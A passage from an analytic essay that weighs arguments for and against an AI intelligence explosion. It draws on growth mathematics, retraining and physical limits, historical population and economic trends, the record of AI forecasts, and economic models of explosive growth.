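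This makes a singularity hard to recognise from data. Ord points out that if a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would always stay finite, though many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Even a doubling time that shrinks towards zero does not prove that a singularity is coming, because ever larger percentage gains at fixed intervals also have this effect. An r above 1 over a few years is therefore only weak evidence of an approaching singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

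### Growth with a floor of three months

If each step in the speed argument must take at least three months, computing speed doubles after two years, three years and three and a half years, and then every three months. From then on, speed grows sixteenfold each year. After four years, when speed would become infinite in the original argument, machines are only 32 times as fast as at the start. After ten years they are more than 500 million times as fast.

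If each step also raises intelligence by 10%, then with the floor on the time per step, the 49th machine arrives after 15 years instead of four. The floor rules out infinitely many steps in a finite time, but it only delays superintelligence by 11 years.

This calculation assumes that each three-month step still brings only one doubling. But designers who think 32 times as fast do eight years of thinking in three months, which in the original argument is enough for four doublings. If they could use all that time, growth would remain super-exponential despite the floor. It would never reach infinity, but it would become so fast that some other limit would have to stop it within a year or two.

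Ord considers it quite plausible that each loop will bring roughly the same percentage gain. In that case, progress in an intelligence explosion would start out exponential, at the pace human researchers set. As AI took over the work, the generation time would fall and growth would become super-exponential. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would be exponential again but much faster. Progress would then level off as AI approached some upper limit.

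Someone who measured only the super-exponential phase might fit a hyperbola to it and predict that growth would become infinite on a particular date. That prediction could be wrong even if the curve fit the data well for a time.

Ord's analysis is therefore a strong objection to the claim that AI capability will reach infinity, which hardly anyone in the field believes, but not to the claim that progress could become much faster. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. The growth curve would have the same shape as before, with no mathematical singularity, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

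### What sets the floor

Some improvement loops are much faster than others. According to Ord, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly, which would limit their use as a way around any minimum time for the slower ones. Repeatedly rewriting its own scaffold may get a model somewhat better results, but it doesn't change the model itself.

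The minimum time for each round of hardware improvement depends on physical work. Thorstad lists mining the materials, building the factories and their equipment, and generating and distributing the power. People could speed up each of these, but it isn't plausible that all of them will become thousands of times faster overnight, and any that stayed slow would be a bottleneck.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore doubts that anyone can know such limits in advance. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), he accepts that some experiments may be impossible to hurry, but argues that others may look slow only because the experimenter isn't clever enough. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a more intelligent researcher might learn the same thing from a series of tiny, quick experiments. This is a good reason not to treat today's generation times as permanent, but it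 gives no reason to expect them to approach zero, as a mathematical singularity requires.

Governments could also set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would apply however quickly laboratories learned to train new models.

### How much retraining slows the loop

The obvious minimum time for each cycle of a software-driven explosion is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this limit matters. It starts from a rough estimate that software must double in quality about five times before automated research becomes twice as fast.

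For the pace of progress to double, training must also become twice as fast, or it will hold up the rest. A laboratory can achieve this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but doubling its pace takes about 20% longer. The delay is more serious in an extreme scenario where one software doubling would have been enough, because two are now needed.

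This calculation assumes that training runs become shorter gradually, as automation advances. If full automation arrives suddenly, the first runs will be long compared with everything else. Forethought also modelled this case, with AI software initially improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite software quality. Cases lower in the table also start with faster software progress.

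| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion last more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or laboratories make large gains without retraining, for example by adjusting finished models or running them more efficiently.

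Infinity appears in this table because the models set no minimum training time. By Ord's theorem, any such minimum would remove the infinity. The minimum may not matter much, because software might reach its own limits first. In Forethought's main estimate, training time halves with every six software doublings. Cutting it from 100 days to one day takes between six and seven halvings, or about 40 doublings, which is a trillionfold improvement in software.

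### Physical limits and hard problems

AI could face several upper limits, and the lowest is the one that matters. Thorstad argues from physical constraints, using computer chips as an example. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy that flows through a circuit, which can overheat it. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and quantum effects become a problem as transistors shrink.

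These limits on shrinking are close. Halving a transistor's width three more times would make it about as wide as an atom, and only 64 times as many would fit in the same area. Engineers might stack circuits in layers or switch to a different technology, and Thorstad accepts that people may find ways around some constraints. But progress would probably slow while they looked for them.

This is a good argument against expecting chips to improve rapidly forever. It is much weaker against a software-driven explosion, which doesn't need better chips. It also applies to only one way of building computers. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the most intelligent program that could run on the same chips.

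Walsh adds limits that come from the problems themselves. No ordinary computer, however fast, can solve an undecidable problem, one for which no general method exists. Other problems are solvable in principle, but the work they require grows too quickly with their size. If a computer can find the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every order, one a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities in the same time.

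People avoid this difficulty by using approximate methods, but Walsh replies that there are limits to how good those can be. Ord gives similar examples of limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead.

These limits are a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could know everything or do anything. They don't imply that machines must stop near the human level, because people face the same hard problems.

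Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have some undiscovered kind of limit. He compares this to Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person is thought to be able to maintain, based on the observation that a primate's brain size predicts the size of its social group. The comparison fits his argument poorly because the limit rises with brain size, and developers can enlarge a network much more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull.

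### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the limit for software by comparing how an AI system is trained with how a person learns. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person performs about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. They assume that training the first AI system able to fully automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ calculations. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient as AI training, though they allow for a range of 100 to a million times.

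A person's education is also far from ideal, so they estimate how much better than human learning the best possible training could be.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
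| Combining the advantages that different people are born with | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The lower figures multiply to about 7,000 and the upper ones to about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper total to ten billion because some of the gains may overlap. When the gap between AI and human learning is included, software has room to become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient. That equals 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, which they put at about tenfold a year.

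They admit that much of this is guesswork, and the estimated gains are far larger than any on record. Training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became about 100 times as efficient in three years, and they don't know of a much bigger gain over any period. Even the lower end of their range is a millionfold improvement, so the range is best read as an argument that the limit is probably not close.

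Progress can stop accelerating before it reaches a distant limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research effort, r, fall by the same amount with every doubling of software and reach zero at the limit. With their median starting r of 1.2, acceleration ends when r drops to 1, after a sixth of the doublings between today's software and the limit. If software could improve by 11 orders of magnitude, progress would stop accelerating after about two. It would then gradually slow down from a pace much faster than today's.

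They ran many simulations with different values for the distance to the limit, the initial speedup when AI takes over the research (between 2 and 32 times), and r. They define such an AI as one that could replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
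| At least ten years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Including the time for retraining hardly changes these results. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either a radically new approach to AI or about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, roughly twice as many as the highest estimate allows.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact figures. They hold the stock of chips constant, which makes the results too low if companies keep buying more. They also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power to 1, which makes the results too high if the true value is lower. The simulations support a large acceleration more strongly than a very long one.

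Three years of AI progress is substantial. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get to o3, an early reasoning model. In this scenario, the progress would start from systems that already matched human experts at AI research.

### What a ceiling rules out

Nothing can grow for ever, and many curves that once rose steeply have levelled off. Sceptics sometimes cite this as an argument against a singularity, but it rules out only infinite growth. Whether AI can reach superintelligence depends on how high the ceiling is, and whether it does so soon also depends on how fast it improves.

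Chalmers doubts that people are close to any such limit, but Walsh sees just as little reason to think the limits are far above us. Walsh largely agrees with Chalmers on the physical limits. He writes that they are likely to be much greater for electronic machines than for biological brains, and in 2017 he expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. But he objects to the idea of a runaway process, and he thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves.

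An intelligence explosion, as Loosemore defines it, needs to reach only 100 to 1,000 times the human level, not infinity. At 1,000 times, if all the gain were in speed, an artificial scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Loosemore would call the rise an explosion of sorts even if it took a century, but the claim now in dispute is that it would take only years.

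A millionfold gain in software, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, may not be enough for superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. They cite a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that starts with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A millionfold gain might turn these into 30 million systems that think 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical expert. That lead is probably much smaller than the cleverest human's lead over a mouse, which is Chalmers's standard. If the limit on software gains is near the top of the range, the lead could be much larger.

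The ceilings most likely to stop AI early are those of present methods. Ord notes that the data available to a laboratory lacks much that people never put into words, so even a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills. Weaknesses in the system that starts the process could also stall progress. Sceptics who argue from ceilings therefore have a better case if they point to the shortcomings of current training rather than the laws of physics, but they have to explain why millions of automated researchers couldn't find a method without those shortcomings.

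## What past growth suggests

Some arguments about a singularity rest on long records of growth rather than on how AI research works. Supporters say that if technology and the economy have been speeding up for centuries, people should expect them to speed up further. Sceptics point to other trends that rose just as steeply and then flattened.

### Kurzweil's law and the complexity brake

According to Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology develops faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Kurzweil presented the law in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with two main kinds of chart. One plots the time between successive milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the computer. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present. The other shows how much computing $1,000 would buy in each year since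 1900. The amount rose at least exponentially through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

The computing chart is better evidence than the list of milestones because it tracks one measurable quantity. Choosing milestones requires judgement, and people know recent events in more detail, so almost any list would cluster near the present.

The physicist Theodore Modis objected that steep growth usually turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, and Thorstad repeats the warning. The simplest S-curve follows dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C), where C is the ceiling and k is the percentage growth rate A would have without one. The growth rate is still 99% of k when A is at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of k at 10% of the ceiling, when A can double only about three more times. Someone with noisy data would hardly notice the slowdown, so a good exponential fit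 is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens. Computing made four such transitions in the twentieth century. Modis's objection that growth eventually levels off would then apply to the whole succession of technologies, and charts of past growth can't show when that succession will end.

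Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that human-level AI would require a scientific understanding of the mind, and that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards it. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks and consist largely of repeated patterns, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed.

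This reply is weak, since a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. But later events have undermined Allen and Greaves's example. Developers built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain, and they understand little of how the models work inside. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online commentary on the debate, treats the complexity brake as a form of diminishing returns. In that form, the brake still applies to AI research, but its strength depends on how quickly research gets harder, which can't be determined from either side's trend.

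### The forecast of infinite population

The best test of such extrapolations is a forecast whose date has now passed. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

They started from the idea that people, unlike flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore improve its living conditions and grow faster. If N is the population and a and k are constants, this gives:

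dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found a k of 0.99:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. The formula typically differed from the original data by about 7%. The table compares the formula with later estimates. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and those for 2025 and 2026 come from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections.

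| Date | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| July 2025 | 131 | 8.23 |
| July 2026 | About 470 | 8.30 |

About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date, 13 November 2026. The exact day was never meant seriously. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

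The forecast seemed accurate for three decades. In 1994, about halfway to the forecast date, the population was larger than predicted, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 (Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). In the mid-1980s, the population would have had to grow by about 2.4% a year to stay on the forecast curve, but it was growing by 1.8%. The break was visible in the growth rate well before it appeared in the totals. Those three decades were also a weak test of the forecast, because the population didn't even double between 1960 and 1990.

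### Why the curve fitted and why it broke

Kremer, an economist, explained the old pattern with two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size.

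Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Population growth rose from about 0.003% a year before farming to about 2% in the 1960s, and over most of that time it was roughly proportional to population. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This comparison is valuable because few of the many formulas that can fit a single rising curve would also predict the differences between isolated societies.

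The second assumption failed. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes grow, and extra resources no longer increase the population. Cohen points out that von Foerster's formula did not allow for this. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports a study that puts the peak at about 9 billion, around 2056.

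The acceleration stopped because people changed what they did with their resources, not because food or land ran short. In Chalmers's terms, this is closer to a motivational defeater than to a structural obstacle. Sceptics can therefore cite the case as a warning that growth may end for a reason missing from the model, but it doesn't support the idea that physical limits will stop AI early.

### Whether AI closes the loop again

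AI may restore the broken link between economic growth and growth in the number of workers. Raising a worker takes about twenty years, and people may choose not to have children, but a company can copy an AI system as fast as its computing power allows. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, who can then make the software more efficient still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise suggests that limits based on human fertility might not apply if machines could replace human labour.

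In this respect, automated AI research resembles the human population before the break. Companies choose how many copies of an AI to run, as parents choose how many children to have, but a company has a strong reason to add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs. A government could change that choice by law.

However, the old loop was much stronger than the new one for a given improvement in technology. In Kremer's model, land is fixed, so extra people reduce output per person. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, income per person is proportional to A ÷ N^(1/3), where A is the level of technology and N is population. When A doubles, N has to rise eightfold to bring income back to its original level. Each doubling of technology therefore supported eight times as many potential inventors. Doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the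 same chips run only about twice as many automated researchers.

This difference changes the threshold for acceleration. Eight times as many inventors speed up progress by a factor of 8^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas slows it by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if 3λ is larger than β, so the returns to research effort, r, only have to be above one third, whereas automated AI research needs an r above 1. Thousands of years of accelerating population growth are therefore good evidence that this kind of loop can run for a long time, but they don't show that the AI version is strong enough to do the same.

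### One curve or a series of steps

Growth in economic output has slowed less than growth in population, so later writers have looked for the same pattern in output. Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. If y is gross world product and s and B are constants, the core of the model is:

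growth rate of y = s × y^B

Roodman added random shocks to the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the economy's path for centuries, and estimated the constants from the whole record. The accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives a B of 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast in percentage terms. With any B above zero, the modeled economy eventually becomes infinite. The fitted model puts the median date for this at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

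Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, and could shoot up or collapse. He also argues that standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If output can be reinvested in every input, including technology, the models usually produce explosive growth.

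The data are a serious weakness. Until 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. For most of its length, Roodman's curve therefore repeats the population curve. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many of these studies use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may not offer more insight than an informal debate.

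Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while the four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. Growth therefore sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than a smooth curve predicts, and has been steadier recently.

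*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three successive periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each new period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before. If another such change followed, output would double in weeks or days. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and a hundredth of those 19 years is about ten weeks.

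Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a change of this kind within a century. There are only two transitions between the three periods, and the method doesn't identify what would cause the next one. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* presents growth modes as an alternative to one continuous acceleration. If growth follows a hyperbola, it should already be speeding up, so a long spell of steady growth is evidence against that view. A steady spell is normal if growth comes in steps, and it is little evidence about whether another step is coming.

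### How unlikely explosive growth is

Thorstad uses the population forecast to argue that fast growth rarely lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but it is forecast to stop growing at a fairly modest total. A singularity would need much more growth. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, so most defenders of the idea assume faster growth, sustained over several orders of magnitude.

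Thorstad calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, the probability someone should give it before looking at the specific evidence. Such a claim needs much more support than a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is physically possible. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion if they start with different priors. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 2%, while someone who started at 10% should move to about 69%.

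Defenders can reply that growth rates have changed by large factors before. The population growth rate in the 1960s was more than 600 times the rate before farming. An observer in 1700 would have been wrong to dismiss sustained growth of 2% a year just because nothing like it had ever happened.

The prior also depends on the comparison class, the set of past cases treated as similar. Technologies and populations that grow quickly often level off, but Roodman counts at least two great accelerations in the growth of the world economy in 10,000 years. Even with those two cases, the estimate depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of output. Two accelerations in 10,000 years imply about a 2% chance per century. But output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, or seven or eight times per acceleration, and it has doubled between six and seven times since 1820, so by that count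 another acceleration is nearly due.

Thorstad's position is stronger than this reply suggests, because the past accelerations took a long time. Population growth took about two centuries to rise from 0.4% to 2% a year. These accelerations are precedents for faster growth, but not for machine intelligence rising a hundredfold within a few years. It is therefore reasonable to give such a rise a low prior while thinking it quite possible that AI will speed up progress considerably. Direct measurements of AI research can bring people with different priors closer together, which further argument about ancient population figures is unlikely to do.

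### The record of recent AI forecasts

Unlike von Foerster's forecast, most recent forecasts of AI have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

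Todd's forecasts were among the more ambitious, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

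Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on total output or employment by now.

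These errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI is about to stall, but they aren't evidence of a feedback loop, because growth at a constant rate can produce the same errors. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a forecaster always expects it to rise by as much as it did the year before. The forecaster predicts 3, 6 and 12 when the actual values are 4, 8 and 16. Every forecast is a quarter too low, although the growth rate never changes.

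Todd made a mistake of this kind. He writes that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and that he had underrated such small gains. He also didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the old trend. The faster trend began when AI was doing very little AI research, so the loop can't have caused it. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. AI's help with research could partly explain that acceleration, but we can't tell from the size of a forecaster's error how much came from that help and how much from extra spending on chips.

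*AI 2027*, a scenario that includes an intelligence explosion, has been one of the most accurate forecasts so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But this record covers only the years before the predicted explosion, when a forecast of fast, steady growth with no explosion could have been just as accurate. Evidence would favor the explosion forecast only if progress kept speeding up as AI did more of the research, while spending on people and chips grew no faster than before.

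## Whether faster AI research would transform the world

A software-driven intelligence explosion would begin inside a few companies' data centres. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that its effects would soon spread much further, as superintelligence solved robotics, made dramatic leaps in other sciences within years and set off an industrial explosion. It also predicts that superintelligence would probably give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect explosions in technology and industry to follow, and consider what a century of technological progress in a decade would mean.

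Even if AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, these forecasts hold only if skill at AI research carries over to other work, the rest of science and industry can speed up, and people adopt the results. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, as Williams notes, but believers in a rapid transformation expect superintelligence to do so far more quickly.

### Whether research skill carries over

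AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research, on the theory that general superintelligence will arrive soon after machines take over the research. Reed (2026) doubts this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that nobody can become good at solving a kind of problem without a supply of such problems, and that the only supply is slow, expensive experience of the real world. Someone learning to run a hospital, for example, has to see how staff and patients respond to a decision, which may take months.

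The objection is an argument against an explosion in general ability, but not against a narrower one in AI research. It is strongest for work in which people write little down. Many copies of an AI system could work in different hospitals at once and pool their experience. They might then learn in far less time than a human career takes, though each copy would still have to wait for its own results.

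### If machines could do most work

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review what economic theory would predict if AI could do most of the work that people do, however it gained that ability. They call growth explosive if world output in a single year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, roughly ten times the usual growth rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

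Their main argument is that if AI can replace workers, the economy can use its output to increase every major input. As Roodman also argued, standard models then usually predict explosive growth.

Suppose output is Y = A × K^d, where A is the level of technology, K is everything the economy can buy more of, now including AI workers, and d measures how strongly output responds to K. Doubling A doubles output, which pays for more K, which raises output again. Once K has grown in proportion to output, Y is proportional to A^(1/(1−d)). If d is 0.8, each doubling of technology eventually multiplies output by 32, and the extra output pays for more research.

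Growth then accelerates if r + d is above 1, where r is the returns to research effort across the economy and d measures how output scales with inputs. If twice as many workers, factories and other inputs produce twice as much, d is 1. A shortage of land or energy would lower d. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from Bloom's work on the US economy, so d has to exceed 0.68. An r that low would rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs an r above 1. The wider economy has a lower threshold because it can also reinvest in machines.

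Their next argument requires only enough chips, with no new technology after AI can replace workers. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, an AI worker as efficient as a person would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output, about what Western countries have historically saved, could then build AI workers and other capital fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. However, computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the price would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

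Output could also make a large one-off jump even if some tasks were never automated. Suppose a tenth of tasks resist automation, AI does the rest almost for free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. People would move to the remaining tasks, and output would rise a hundredfold. That is growth of about 58% a year if it takes ten years, but only 12% if it takes forty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

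None of these arguments requires superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Steady progress that reached human-level AI in 2040 could set off the same growth. Erdil's more recent views show that someone can expect full automation but doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. In a November 2026 debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

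### What could hold growth back

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. For each objection, the last column of the table adds what would be false if the objection were correct.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Limits on training deny the ability, limits on use only the effects |
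| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | The effects |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | Unlikely | A fast rise in broad ability |
| People can't trust AI to do as they intend | Unlikely | The effects |
| Research across the economy is too hard | Very unlikely | The effects |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Only the measured effects |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | The effects |
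| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | The effects |
| Physics limits production | Very unlikely | Endless growth of either kind |

Most of these objections could be true even if there were an explosion in AI ability. Naam, however, argues that there would be no explosion because the improvement loop is too weak.

One reply to concerns about energy and land is that the limits are still distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold. Even without gains in efficiency, a hundredfold rise in output would allow more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year. It might not be possible to build factories that fast, but China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, without AI to help with construction.

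The effect of regulation is harder to judge. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers carried both abroad and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect similar pressure against limits on AI. But even if every country eventually adopts AI, a law that spreads the change over several decades would be enough to keep growth below 30%.

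If nine objections each had an independent 10% chance of being right, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections aren't independent, since AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that putting the chance below 20% would be unreasonable. Their models have only described economies that grew much more slowly, which is a good reason not to be more confident.

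### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that accelerating growth was already on its way. He argues that whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the economy relies more and more on information, which keeps getting cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, even free computing eventually makes little difference, because people still need things that information can't replace, such as food.

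In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. Before that, capital's share of income rises, and this rise can serve as an early sign. The table compares Nordhaus's results, which use US data up to about 2015, with those of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which revisited the tests in July 2026.

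| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Omitted as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century too slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Omitted, since the ratio might fall |
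| Information's share of capital is rising | Yes, but over a century too slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Statistics are missing large productivity gains | No | Not yet measured |

Nordhaus also found no sign of acceleration in what Americans buy. Among 89 kinds of spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of the total.

The Stanford researchers added other indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. Of their twelve indicators, two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". However, they compare recent figures with the level of the trend in 2010, so a share that has simply kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence.

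In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, said that a productivity "liftoff" had begun after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The lab's tracker still shows no break in productivity growth. Both could be right, because growth can double from a low rate and stay within its historical range. The doubled rate would still be far below 30%.

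These tests are good evidence that AI had not transformed the US economy by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the future. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, the rate of innovation in Nordhaus's model never changes. His tests therefore measure whether capital is gradually replacing labour, not whether Good's loop has started, and they would have given the same results if a laboratory had fully automated its research the month before. Extrapolating the slow trend in capital's share to 2100 also assumes that nothing speeds it up.

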